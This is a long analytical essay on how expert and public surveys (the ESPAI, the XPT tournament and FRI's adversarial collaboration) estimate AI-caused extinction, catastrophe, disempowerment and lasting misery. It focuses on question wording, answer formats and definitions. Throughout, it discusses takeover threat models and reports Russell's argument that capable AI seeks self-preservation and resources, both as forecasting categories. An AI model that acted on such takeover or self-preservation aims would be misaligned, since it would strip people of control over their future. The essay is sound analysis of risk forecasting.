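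### Why the single percentage came out higher

Only the long-run impact question assumes that HLMI exists, but this difference alone should have had the opposite effect. Suppose a respondent thinks HLMI has an 80% chance of ever existing, and a 10% chance of causing disaster if it does. If no other AI could cause a disaster, the respondent should answer 10% to the long-run impact question and 8% (0.8 × 0.1) to the AI-advances variant.

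The order could reverse if weaker AI is dangerous too. Terrorists might use it to design a pandemic long before machines can do every job. "Future AI advances" would cover that, but the long-run impact question is only about the effects of HLMI. Weaker AI would have to be very dangerous to account for the whole gap, though. Leaving aside disempowerment that respondents don't consider extremely bad, HLMI can contribute at most 9 of the 16.2 points, even if everyone is certain that it will exist. The remaining 7.2 points, or 44% of the total, would have to come from weaker systems. Some researchers may believe this, but it fits poorly with the loss-of-control variant having the highest mean, since weaker systems should be easier to control.

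Some respondents may find disempowerment acceptable, which could explain part of the gap without any inconsistency in their answers. A researcher might expect AI to take over running the world and do it well, and so give a high probability to permanent disempowerment while rating the long-run impact "on balance good". The number of respondents who think this way is unknown.

The answer format may matter more. In the 2022 questionnaire, the long-run impact question has five boxes that start at 0%, with a running total that must reach 100%. A respondent can add to the worst option only by taking from another, and one who reaches 100% before getting to the last box will leave it at zero. The extinction-or-disempowerment question has a single box, so the answer doesn't have to add up to 100% with any others.

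Respondents who have no idea how likely an outcome is may also type 50% when given one box, but give each option 20% when given five. If one respondent in ten did this, the mean on the single-box question would be 3 points higher for that reason alone, and the median might not change. This would produce the pattern in the results, where the medians for "extremely bad" and for AI advances agree but the means are far apart.

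Material earlier in the survey could add to the effect by making disaster easier to imagine. Before the extinction-or-disempowerment question, some respondents had probably just read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a sufficiently capable system will try to preserve itself and acquire resources. Others had read a definition of AI safety research that mentions existential risks.

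Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, offers a more general account. In this theory people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has a degree of support, *s*, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems when a person thinks about it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

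P(A, B) = *s*(A) / [*s*(A) + *s*(B)]

Naming the parts of a general description tends to increase its total support, because each name brings to mind reasons and examples that the general description does not. People may therefore assign a higher probability to "death from heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" than to "death from a natural cause", although the two mean the same thing.

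AI Impacts' long-run impact question lists four alternatives to the worst option, each with its own box. In the extinction-or-disempowerment question, the only alternative is that the disaster doesn't happen, so respondents must think for themselves of all the ways the future could go well or turn out ordinary. This question also mentions disempowerment, which the long-run impact question doesn't. The loss-of-control variant also specifies a mechanism.

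Some invented numbers show how these differences could add up:

| What respondents see | Support for the disaster | Support for the alternatives | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" beside four named alternatives | 1.0 | 10 | 9% |
| The same disaster with no alternatives named | 1.0 | 6 | 14% |
| Disempowerment named as well | 1.2 | 6 | 17% |
| Loss of control named as well | 1.4 | 6 | 19% |

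The imagined respondents have the same information and general outlook throughout. Modest changes in what comes to mind are enough to move their answer from 9% to 19%, about the range of the 2023 means. This doesn't prove that support theory explains the results. AI Impacts did not run a direct test, which would give random groups the same category in both formats, with the same assumption about HLMI.

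However, wording had large effects elsewhere in the same survey. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would reach high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is defined by tasks, and others when machines would reach the same standard in every occupation. The forecast date for a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues found the difference surprising, since occupations consist largely of tasks.

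Neither question names lasting suffering, an outcome worse than extinction. Support theory suggests that respondents may give it little or no probability when it is only an unmentioned part of "extremely bad" or "disempowerment", even if they would give it some when asked directly. Naming it would probably raise the figure but wouldn't in itself make it more accurate, because a vivid description can just as easily lead people to overestimate a danger.

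### Comparing each person's two answers

Much of this uncertainty comes from comparing different groups of respondents. Each respondent answered at most one variant of the extinction-or-disempowerment question, so individual answers can't explain the odd result about loss of control. But in 2023 almost everyone answered both one variant and the long-run impact question, which gives more than 2,600 pairs of answers.

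If a respondent gave 20% to "extremely bad" and 5% to extinction or disempowerment, at least 15 of the 20 points must be for something else, assuming the respondent was consistent and the condition about HLMI didn't affect the answers. Averaging these differences over all respondents, with negative differences counted as zero, would give a minimum for *x*, the probability of extremely bad outcomes other than extinction or disempowerment. The true value could be higher, because someone who answered 10% to both questions might have had the same futures in mind each time, or might have been thinking of tyranny for the first and comfortable captivity for the second.

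The paired answers would also show which response patterns produced the gap in the means. If the gap came mainly from people who typed 50% in the single box and 20% in each of the five, the format would be the likely cause. If it came from people who gave high probabilities to both disempowerment and good outcomes, it would be more plausible that they considered some forms of disempowerment acceptable. Pairing can't show whether the futures behind a positive difference are better or worse than extinction. A 15-point difference could stand for mass unemployment or endless torture, and distinguishing between them would require a further question or the respondent's own comments.

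AI Impacts has published the anonymised 2023 responses, so outside analysts can make this comparison if the file keeps each person's answers together. The reanalysis that AI Impacts released in December 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), covers only respondents' forecasts of when AI would reach various milestones and expressly sets aside the questions about its overall impact. The code and source data are open, and AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* invites others to run their own analyses.

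The timing answers that Adamczewski examined could help test whether the condition that HLMI will exist explains the gap between respondents' two answers. About half of the 1,714 people who forecast HLMI gave a probability that it would exist within 40 years, and roughly 15% of that half gave 95% or more. Assuming that HLMI will exist changes almost nothing for those respondents, about 130 people, so a gap between their two answers would need another explanation. AI Impacts also chose at random who would rate the eleven scenarios before answering the long-run impact question. Comparing those respondents with the rest would show whether thinking about authoritarian rule and other harms changed the probability they gave to "extremely bad".

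## 2022: the forecasting tournament counts deaths and survivors

The XPT overlapped with the second ESPAI in the summer of 2022, but its participants had about four months to think instead of 15 minutes, and its organisers defined disaster by the number of people who died or survived. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, explained why in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Earlier estimates of AI risk were very hard to compare because their definitions ranged from people finding AI annoying to AI causing human extinction. FRI therefore spent about six months writing definitions, including about three pages on what an AI-caused existential catastrophe meant.

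### Four stages and two kinds of payment

The 169 participants first made forecasts privately. They then joined teams made up of either superforecasters or experts from every field, and revised their answers. In the third stage, FRI merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Everyone answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe, plus a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions. Participants wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts. Teammates voted on whose comments had helped most, and FRI paid the winners.

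FRI set money aside for questions that would have an answer by 2024 or 2030 and promised bonuses under a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters the best expected score when they report what they believe. A common example is the quadratic penalty (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance minimises the expected penalty by answering 20%.

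For later dates, reciprocal scoring replaces *o* with *m*, the typical forecast of a group whose answers the participant can't see. In a quadratic version, a participant who predicts that this forecast will be *q* receives the penalty (*q* − *m*)².

FRI's headline figures are the participants' own probabilities, which Karger calls "unincentivised". The tournament rewarded participants for predicting what others would say. Making those predictions may have led them to think harder about their own answers, but nobody earned more by reporting their own probabilities honestly and carefully.

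*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) had tested the method on questions that would soon be resolved. About 1,500 members of the public were divided into three groups. The first was not rewarded for accuracy, the second was paid for being close to the truth, and the third was paid for predicting superforecasters' forecasts. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the unpaid group. This is good evidence that predicting a well-informed group's answers makes people more careful. It can't show that the well-informed group is right about 2100, and if the group shares a mistake, the method rewards people for predicting that mistake.

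Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* discusses a different worry about incentives. Nobody can collect a prize after humanity dies out, so a forecaster who cares about winning might lean towards predicting survival. But most of the prize money rewarded other things, such as persuasive arguments and accurate forecasts of smaller events, so this bias was probably small.

### What the two thresholds count

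For the extinction question, as Hadshar quotes it, forecasters estimated the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2030, 2050 or 2100. The tournament defined a catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years.

For every date the tournament used, any outcome that counts as extinction also counts as a catastrophe, because the population can't fall below 5,000 that soon unless far more than a tenth of it dies within some five-year period. If AI never killed more than 10% of people in any five-year period, then after 80 years at least 0.9¹⁶ of humanity, about 19%, would not have been killed by AI. Even if births had also stopped, many of today's children would still be alive in 2100.

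The table applies both thresholds to the five test outcomes and to some variations on them.

| Future | AI catastrophe | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone by 2100 (outcome 1) | Yes | Yes |
| Humans live tolerably under AI, without mass death (outcome 2) | No | No |
| Humans live in lasting misery under AI, without mass death (outcome 3) | No | No |
| Humans live in lasting misery under a human regime, without mass death (outcome 4) | No | No |
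| Vast numbers of artificial minds suffer while humans prosper (outcome 5) | No | No |
| AI kills a fifth of humanity within five years and enslaves the rest | Yes | No |
| AI kills all but 4,000 people and keeps them captive | Yes | Yes |
| AI-run camps kill 1% of humanity every year for fifty years | No | No |

The camps would kill about 5% of humanity in any five years, half the share required to meet the threshold. If births kept the population at eight billion, the camps would kill four billion people in all without ever meeting the threshold, because it counts only deaths within a five-year window.

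The extinction category includes futures in which the few survivors are held captive, which could be worse than extinction. It also includes futures in which 4,000 free survivors rebuild civilisation, which is hardly extinction. An article in Scientific American argues that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. FRI's threshold of 5,000 survivors is still very strict, because AI would have to kill all but one in every 1.6 million of the world's eight billion people to reach it. The same article points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, about 160 times the threshold.

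AI also has to cause the deaths. Participants interpreted this broadly, discussing mechanisms such as engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains. If AI designed a pathogen that killed a billion people, those deaths could count as both an AI catastrophe and a biological one. Karger gives such overlap as one reason why people who were worried about AI also tended to give high estimates for other risks. In outcome 4, the cause could be hard to establish. If a dictator starved a region and used AI only to watch the borders, people could reasonably disagree about whether AI had caused the famine.

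Karger described extinction and catastrophe as two types of "existential catastrophe", but neither matches the definition that Greaves discusses. A plague that kills a tenth of humanity meets the tournament's catastrophe threshold, but it isn't existential under that definition if humanity fully recovers. The definition does cover a permanent tyranny that kills too few people to meet either threshold.

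The same difference affects a comparison with *The Precipice* (2020), in which the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2120 at 10%. Hadshar lists this figure beside the tournament's extinction forecasts and calls Ord's definition "strictly broader". That is nearly right, since Ord's definition covers any destruction of humanity's long-term potential. But if only a small group survived and then rebuilt, the outcome would be extinction under the XPT's definition and not an existential catastrophe under Ord's.

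### What participants forecast

Hadshar reports the medians below for AI. The experts are AI specialists only, 30 of whom answered the question on catastrophe and 29 the question on extinction. Each ratio is one median divided by the other.

| Group | Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | Catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts | Extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
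| AI experts | Ratio | 17.5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Superforecasters (88) | Catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters (88) | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters (88) | Ratio | 100 | 24 | 5.6 |

The experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is four times their median for extinction, and the superforecasters' is 5.6 times theirs. A forecaster who held both of the experts' medians would expect one in four AI catastrophes to end in extinction, and one who held both of the superforecasters' medians would expect fewer than one in five. The ratio is much higher for 2030 in both groups, perhaps because participants thought that early AI systems might help to kill a great many people but would be too weak to kill almost everyone.

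The gap between the two forecasts is the probability that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity but leaves at least 5,000 people alive. For the imagined expert, it is 9 percentage points. The expert would give the same two forecasts whether all 9 points stood for disasters from which humanity recovers or for conquest followed by slavery. The 12% excludes misery without mass death, so the gap does too.

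The two groups disagreed more about extinction than about catastrophe. The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction by 2100, and under six times for catastrophe. Months of argument did little to change this. The experts' median for extinction fell from 6% in the opening stage to 3% by the end, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Dropouts may explain some of the experts' fall. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger thinks attrition had little effect on the final figures, since those who stayed mostly kept their opening views.

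Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave even lower figures. Among the top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal score, the medians for 2100 were 1.82% for catastrophe and 0.088% for extinction, a ratio of about 21. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, had medians of 3% and 0.24%. Hadshar warns against reading too much into these results. The superforecasters did better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small social group and have spent years discussing forecasts with each other.

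Critics have also questioned who took part. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said that the experts were a convenience sample, chosen from about 500 applicants willing to commit to a long project, and that some of the discussion was poor. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part. At the other extreme, three superforecasters declined because they thought the risks weren't real enough to be worth forecasting.

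Later results haven't settled which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts 38 of the tournament's 172 questions as resolved, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on them. The forecasts are also old for this field, since participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

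Unlike the ESPAI's long-run impact question, the tournament's main questions didn't ask participants to assume that advanced AI would exist. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked for the chance of extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The starting figures differ from those in the table because only some participants answered the follow-up. The follow-up question also left out the 5,000-person threshold, but that change is probably too small to explain a threefold or fourfold rise.

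### Arguments against extinction that don't apply to misery

Each team summarized its members' reasoning, and Hadshar groups the arguments in those summaries. Many of the arguments for a low extinction figure concern the difficulty of killing the last few people. Millions live in very remote places, and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. One team pointed to the two million inhabitants of the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand people in uncontacted tribes. Another compared remote villagers to raccoons, which an AI would have no reason to exterminate because they pose little or no threat to it.

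These are sensible reasons to doubt that the population will fall below 5,000. But an AI doesn't need to reach every village to control the world's armies, power stations and food supply. The chance of extinction through an AI takeover can be written as

P(extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction, given takeover)

The argument about remote people lowers only the last term, the chance that a takeover ends in extinction. A forecaster might give takeover a 10% chance and at first expect half of all takeovers to end in extinction, which makes the chance of extinction 5%. If the argument persuades this forecaster that only a tenth would, the chance of extinction falls to 1%. The chance of takeover is still 10%, so the chance of a takeover with survivors rises from 5% to 9%.

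An AI that ignores remote villagers because they don't matter to its plans has no reason to torment them. Lasting misery among survivors would need a further cause, such as an AI that finds some use for captive people or a human ruler who wants to dominate them. The argument about remote people is therefore almost no evidence for or against misery. The next table shows other arguments from the teams that are relevant to it.

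| Argument for a low forecast | Extinction | Loss of control to AI | Lasting misery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI won't arrive in time | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely under AI or an AI-backed regime |
| Remote people are too costly to kill | Less likely | No effect | No effect |
| AI won't have ill intent | Deliberate killing less likely, but not killing as a side effect | Little effect | Deliberate cruelty by AI less likely |
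| People won't let AI run critical systems | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely under AI, but a human regime could still use AI for surveillance |
| AI may look for resources in space instead of on Earth | Less likely | Perhaps less likely | Perhaps less likely under AI |

A superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% can therefore reflect strong doubt that AI will ever become powerful, or a belief that a powerful AI would leave some people alone. The first reason would also justify a low figure for outcome 3 (lasting misery under AI), but the second would not. The teams' summaries include both reasons, and the median doesn't show how much each contributed.

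### The case for counting, and what went unasked

Death thresholds let a later judge settle a forecast by counting. They also let two people argue about the same event, which Karger considers necessary for progress. The same thresholds can apply to every cause, which makes the causes comparable.

Forecasts for nuclear war and AI can be compared directly because the tournament defined catastrophe and extinction by the same counts of deaths and survivors for each cause. The superforecasters gave nuclear catastrophe a 4% chance by 2100 and AI catastrophe 2.13%, but they considered extinction from AI more likely, at 0.38% compared with 0.074% for nuclear weapons. The ratio of catastrophe to extinction is therefore about 54 for nuclear weapons and 5.6 for AI. Participants evidently expected a nuclear catastrophe to leave many survivors and thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely to end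 in extinction.

Having a question that a later judge can settle matters less here, though, because FRI didn't plan to wait until 2100 to reward anyone. Reciprocal scoring doesn't require a countable event, so participants could have predicted what others would say about permanent dictatorship or lasting misery, as they did for extinction. They would still have needed a shared definition, since otherwise each would be guessing how the others had read the question. That definition would have been hard to write, but FRI was already prepared to write one three pages long.

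Some readers objected to the gap when the results came out. One asked why a tournament named after existential risk had left out futures in which humans survive but permanently lose control, and guessed that extinction and catastrophe were easier to define. Another wanted future tournaments to add three outcomes: a world takeover by dictators, a "hellscape" in which most people live worse than today with little hope of improvement, and permanent loss of control to AI. The first two correspond to outcomes 3 and 4 at their worst, and loss of control would also cover the tolerable life of outcome 2. The Forecasting Research Institute later asked a smaller group about a broader category of disaster.

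The objection is strongest for anyone who uses the forecasts to set priorities. A government that relied on the XPT alone would see a benefit in measures that prevent mass death, but none in measures that only make a permanent tyranny less likely. It might even prefer a policy that made AI-backed dictatorship more likely, if the dictatorship kept deaths low.

### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

FRI also asked the extinction questions to several hundred members of the public, recruited through the online platform Prolific. They gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fall between the experts' and the superforecasters'.

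FRI then asked the same people again in a different format. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X" instead of giving a percentage. The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5%, or 1 in 20, to 1 in 15 million, which is smaller by a factor of 750,000. The median for AI-caused extinction fell to 1 in 30 million.

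The new figures aren't necessarily better. The tournament's experts and superforecasters agreed that natural causes such as asteroids have about a 0.004% (1 in 25,000) chance of ending humanity by 2100. The public's revised figure for all causes is 600 times smaller than that. In a follow-up, FRI removed the lowest of its examples, and several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. They may have picked it to mean "very unlikely".

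Examples can also improve an answer. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting, and Rodriguez first guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez raised the estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to the correct figure of about 1 in 50,000. Examples of rare events therefore don't always lower people's estimates.

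The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) changed the examples and the answer format at the same time, so its experiment can't separate their effects. Commenters on FRI's announcement disagreed about which change mattered more. One thought that percentages draw people towards numbers between 1 and 99. Another suspected that the long list of rare events had more influence, and suggested testing rare examples with percentages and more common examples with odds.

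Would AI researchers' answers collapse in the same way? In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace doubts that the effect seriously undermines the ESPAI's median of 5%, for several reasons:

- A respondent who really believes 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%.
- Many respondents gave 10% or 50%. If 5% secretly means almost nothing, it is unclear what these answers mean.
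- Researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines give similar or slightly higher figures than those who have thought little. If meeting a few examples of rare events were enough to make people abandon their estimates, the opposite would be more likely.
- Grace knows of only one experiment that has found the effect, and even if it is real, the lower answers might not be the more reliable ones.

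Grace accepts that many answers of 0% or 1% may stand for much smaller probabilities, but replacing them with smaller values would not change the median and would barely change the mean.

The point about whole numbers is less convincing than it seems, because the public's first median for extinction from any cause was also 5%, and those respondents ended up at 1 in 15 million. Rather than rounding, they may have had no definite number in mind and taken their cue from the form of the question both times. The comparison between researchers who have thought more and less about the subject is better evidence because it concerns the right population. Its weakness is that people who find a danger plausible are more likely to spend time thinking about it.

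The effect may be smaller for the XPT's own participants. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, argued that most of the experts already had considered views and that superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030 supports this, because it was 0.0001%, or one in a million, even though they answered in percentages. Another commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous, since even a thousandfold drop would transform the results. FRI had not yet tried the new format on either group when Karger was interviewed in 2024.

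### Separating the format from the definition

Respondents in the experiment with the public estimated the chance of human extinction both times, so the method of asking changed but the event didn't, and the results provide no evidence about outcomes worse than extinction. In the tournament's main questions, participants gave percentages throughout, but the event varied. The experts' median was 3% for extinction and 12% for catastrophe. The 5% in the ESPAI and the 3% or 0.38% in the XPT differ in the definition of the event, the people asked, the time limit and the amount of discussion, so the gap between them can't be used to measure the effect of any one of these.

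To measure both effects together, researchers could randomly assign people to four versions of a question:

| Event | Answer as a percentage | Answer as "1 in X", with rare examples |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | A | B |
| Extinction or lasting misery | C | D |

Comparing A with B shows the effect of the format, and comparing A with C shows the effect of adding misery to the definition. D shows whether the effect of the definition depends on the format. It may well do so, because people who use the lowest example to mean "negligible" would give the same answer in B and D, even if they thought lasting misery was several times as likely as extinction.

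## 2023 and 2024: forecasters are asked about collapse and low well-being

After the XPT, FRI tried to find out why the participants had disagreed so strongly about AI. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to locate the source of their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes two groups of 11. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The concerned group was made up of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, whom FRI expected to put the risk above 10%. FRI found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

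Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, held one-to-one video calls, and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. Because FRI chose people for their disagreement, the two groups' median forecasts are weak evidence of expert opinion in general. The project is more useful for comparing definitions of disaster, since the same 22 people gave forecasts for several of them.

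### Extinction or "unrecoverable collapse"

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as any of the following:

- Humanity goes extinct.
- World output stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years without a break, starting before 2100.
- The human population stays below 1 million for at least a million years without a break, starting before 2100.

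FRI called the second and third conditions "unrecoverable collapse". By the end of the project, the concerned group's median forecast had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptical group's had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%.

The definition corrects an oddity in the XPT, where 4,000 survivors who later rebuilt civilisation would have counted as extinction. It also covers one of Greaves's examples of existential catastrophe, a small population that never gets beyond subsistence. The condition on output adds less than it seems to. $1 trillion divided among eight billion people is $125 each per year, which is too little to live on, so output could stay that low only if most people had died. One sceptic started with a forecast of 0.1% and raised it after noticing that a collapse before 2100 would count even if the last people died in 2220. The same person later did the output calculation during the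 project, concluded that at least 85% of the population would be dead, and lowered the forecast from 0.3% to 0.2%.

| Outcome | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse? |
|---|---|
| 1. Everyone dies | Yes |
| 2. Tolerable life under AI | Only if population or output stays below the threshold |
| 3. Lasting misery under AI | Only if population or output stays below the threshold |
| 4. Lasting misery under a human regime that AI keeps in power | Only if population or output stays below the threshold |
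| 5. Vast suffering of artificial minds | Only if humans also die out or collapse |

The definition therefore excludes a populous, productive world whose people are miserable, however long the misery lasts. A world of 900,000 people meets it whether they are captives or contented farmers.

Outcome 4 doesn't qualify as a catastrophe because the dictatorship's population and economy are too large. It could still meet FRI's rule on causes. FRI would say that AI had caused a catastrophe if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believed it would not have happened without AI developments after 2022, and this could be true of a dictatorship that depended on AI.

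The main definition is less clear about whose output counts after an AI takeover. In a separate question about economic growth, FRI excluded production by AI that humans don't control, but the main definition has no such rule. If it did, a takeover that left billions of people with almost no economy of their own could count as a collapse, and some versions of outcomes 2 and 3 would qualify.

FRI also defined humans as biological creatures and specified that there is no catastrophe if everyone chooses to become a digital entity. The definition would not cover any later suffering by those digital people.

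The wording affected individual forecasts. The most pessimistic participant went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but doesn't kill everyone at once, perhaps because it keeps some humans for trade with distant aliens. They put about 10% on a takeover without extinction. Their forecast fell because they changed their view of what AI would do with humans after taking over, and they gave no sign of expecting humans to stay in control.

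Some of the sceptics' arguments are also reasons to expect survivors. One asked, "Why not assume subjugation or even uneven cooperation?" Another pointed out that an AI needn't defeat humanity to use it. Unlike the XPT teams' argument about remote villagers, these arguments imply that an AI would have a motive for keeping people captive. A forecaster who accepted them should lower the figure for extinction and might have to raise the one for outcome 3.

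As a check on the main result, FRI asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The medians were 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics. The sceptics' figure is about eight times their forecast for existential catastrophe, so many of them evidently expected survivors to recover. But the groups were still far apart, and Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive.

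### The survey on long-term outcomes

FRI added a survey after one participant suggested asking about a wider range of futures. It came closer to asking about suffering than anything in the ESPAI or the XPT. The survey listed eleven mutually exclusive outcomes and asked how likely each was by 2100, assuming that nothing other than AI caused extinction first. It defined "powerful AI" as AI that outperforms humans at the cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

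| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Humans intentionally use powerful AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Powerful AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| Powerful AI causes extinction that neither humans nor AI intended | 3% | 0.01% |
| Population falls below 50% of its 2023 level, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Well-being above 8 out of 10 | 38% | 13.5% |
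| Well-being from 4 to 8 | 10% | 25.5% |
| Well-being below 4, mainly through deliberate human harm | 2% | 4% |
| Well-being below 4, mainly through AI without human intent | 1% | 2.5% |
| Powerful AI developed but not widely deployed | 4% | 20.4% |
| Powerful AI not developed | 12% | 10% |
| Other | 4% | 1% |

In all four well-being outcomes, people have deployed powerful AI, humanity has survived, and the population is at least half its 2023 level. In the two low well-being outcomes, "Median human well-being is <4/10", and they differ only in the cause. In one, low well-being is "primarily due to humans intentionally using AI to cause great harm", with a global surveillance dystopia as the example. In the other, it is "primarily due to AI lowering well-being without intentional direction from humans", for instance through misalignment, accidents or side effects. The first corresponds roughly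 to outcome 4 and the second to outcome 3, although neither requires the misery to last.

The sceptics gave both of these outcomes a higher probability than the concerned group did. The sceptics' two medians add up to 6.5% and the concerned group's to 3%, though adding medians is only approximate. The concerned group gave extinction a much higher probability than the sceptics did, 15.5% compared with 0.06%.

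Part of the reason could be that people who expect extinction have less probability left for other outcomes. Comparing only the four outcomes in which people deploy powerful AI and most of humanity survives allows for this. The concerned group's medians for those outcomes add to 51%, and low well-being makes up about 6% of that total. The sceptics' medians add to 45.5%, and low well-being makes up about 14% of it. The sceptics, who thought extinction less likely, were therefore more pessimistic than the concerned group about life among the survivors.

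Both groups also thought deliberate harm by humans was a more likely cause of low well-being than AI acting without human direction. If they were right, a question limited to loss of control would leave out the larger part of the danger.

These results come from very few people. FRI discarded one sceptic's answers on well-being because the original question contained a mistake. That left ten sceptics, and a median could move if two or three of them changed their minds. Still, the sceptics' median for deliberate harm was higher than at least three-quarters of the concerned group's answers.

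FRI then extended the period to a thousand years and asked participants to estimate the chance that any of six bad outcomes would occur: the three kinds of extinction, the halved population and the two kinds of low well-being.

| When one of the six occurs | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

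Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as much greater agreement, with the concerned group at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. They obtained those totals by subtracting the bottom row from 100%. Adding the other three rows instead gives nearly equal totals, 39% for the concerned group and 39.6% for the sceptics. The two methods give different results because medians don't have to add up to 100%.

The groups agreed because the category was broader and the period was longer, and the forecasts for 2100 help to separate these two effects. On the main question, the concerned group's median was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, a ratio of about 170. With the broader category and the same deadline, the medians were 35% and 7.6%, a ratio of less than five.

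Most of the sceptics' increase seems to come from low well-being. Their separate medians for the six outcomes add up to 7.56%, almost exactly their combined figure, and the two low-well-being outcomes account for 6.5 points of that. The concerned group's medians add up to 23.5%, well short of their combined figure of 35%, so that figure can't be divided up this way.

For the period after 2100, FRI asked only about the six outcomes together. The sceptics' 20% for 2200 to 3023 therefore can't be divided between extinction, misery, a population that halves and then recovers, and the other outcomes. The combined question also counts outcomes that are only temporary. A temporary disaster has many chances to occur over a thousand years, so the sceptics' total is a poor guide to how likely they thought permanent disasters were.

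### What a score below 4 means

FRI measured well-being by life evaluation, in which people rate their own lives. Our World in Data describes the standard question, the Cantril ladder. Respondents imagine a ladder on which 10 is the best possible life for them and 0 the worst, and say where they stand now.

The survey used the method of the World Happiness Report, which averages the answers within each country. FRI then took the score of the median country as "median human well-being". For 2020 to 2022, this was Bolivia's score of 5.684. The median country's score could differ greatly from the median person's. For example, if 51 countries score 6 and 50 score 0, the median is 6, even if nearly everyone lives in the countries that score 0. Medians of 3.9 and 0.1 also fall in the same category.

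A life rated below 4 need not be worse than death. The Happier Lives Institute's *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026) lists several attempts to find the score at which people stop regarding life as worth living:

- 0.56, from 70 people in Ghana and Kenya who said where on a ladder life becomes worse than dying
- 1.26, from 79 people in the UK who used a life-satisfaction scale
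- 2.00, from 75 people in the UK, using time trade-offs, a method from health research
- 2.49, from 35 people who said at what level they would prefer being alive to being dead

The samples are small and the questions differ, but every estimate is well below 4. The 1.26 comes from *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, a pilot study in which Samuelsson and colleagues (2023) also asked at what score people are neither satisfied nor dissatisfied. The average answer was 5.3, so a score just under 4 is on the dissatisfied side of the scale but far above the point at which these respondents would be indifferent to dying.

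Low scores are also common already. *Global life satisfaction distribution*, a forum post, models roughly a third of the world's population as scoring below 4 in 2020, but only about 6% as scoring below 0.949, the assumed point at which life stops being worth living. FRI's category includes both a future in which the median country scores 3.9 and one in which it scores 0.5. The first would be much worse than the present, but most people in it might still be glad to be alive, and a totalist would probably prefer it to extinction. The same totalist might prefer extinction to the second.

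The 6.5% is therefore neither an estimate of the probability of outcomes worse than extinction nor an upper limit on it. If AI killed 60% of humanity and enslaved the rest, that would count as population decline in the survey, because the well-being outcomes require at least half the population to remain. Ladder scores could also miss misery. People rate their lives against the best possible life for them, and those born into a permanent tyranny might not imagine anything much better than what they have. Under a surveillance state, they might also be afraid to answer honestly.

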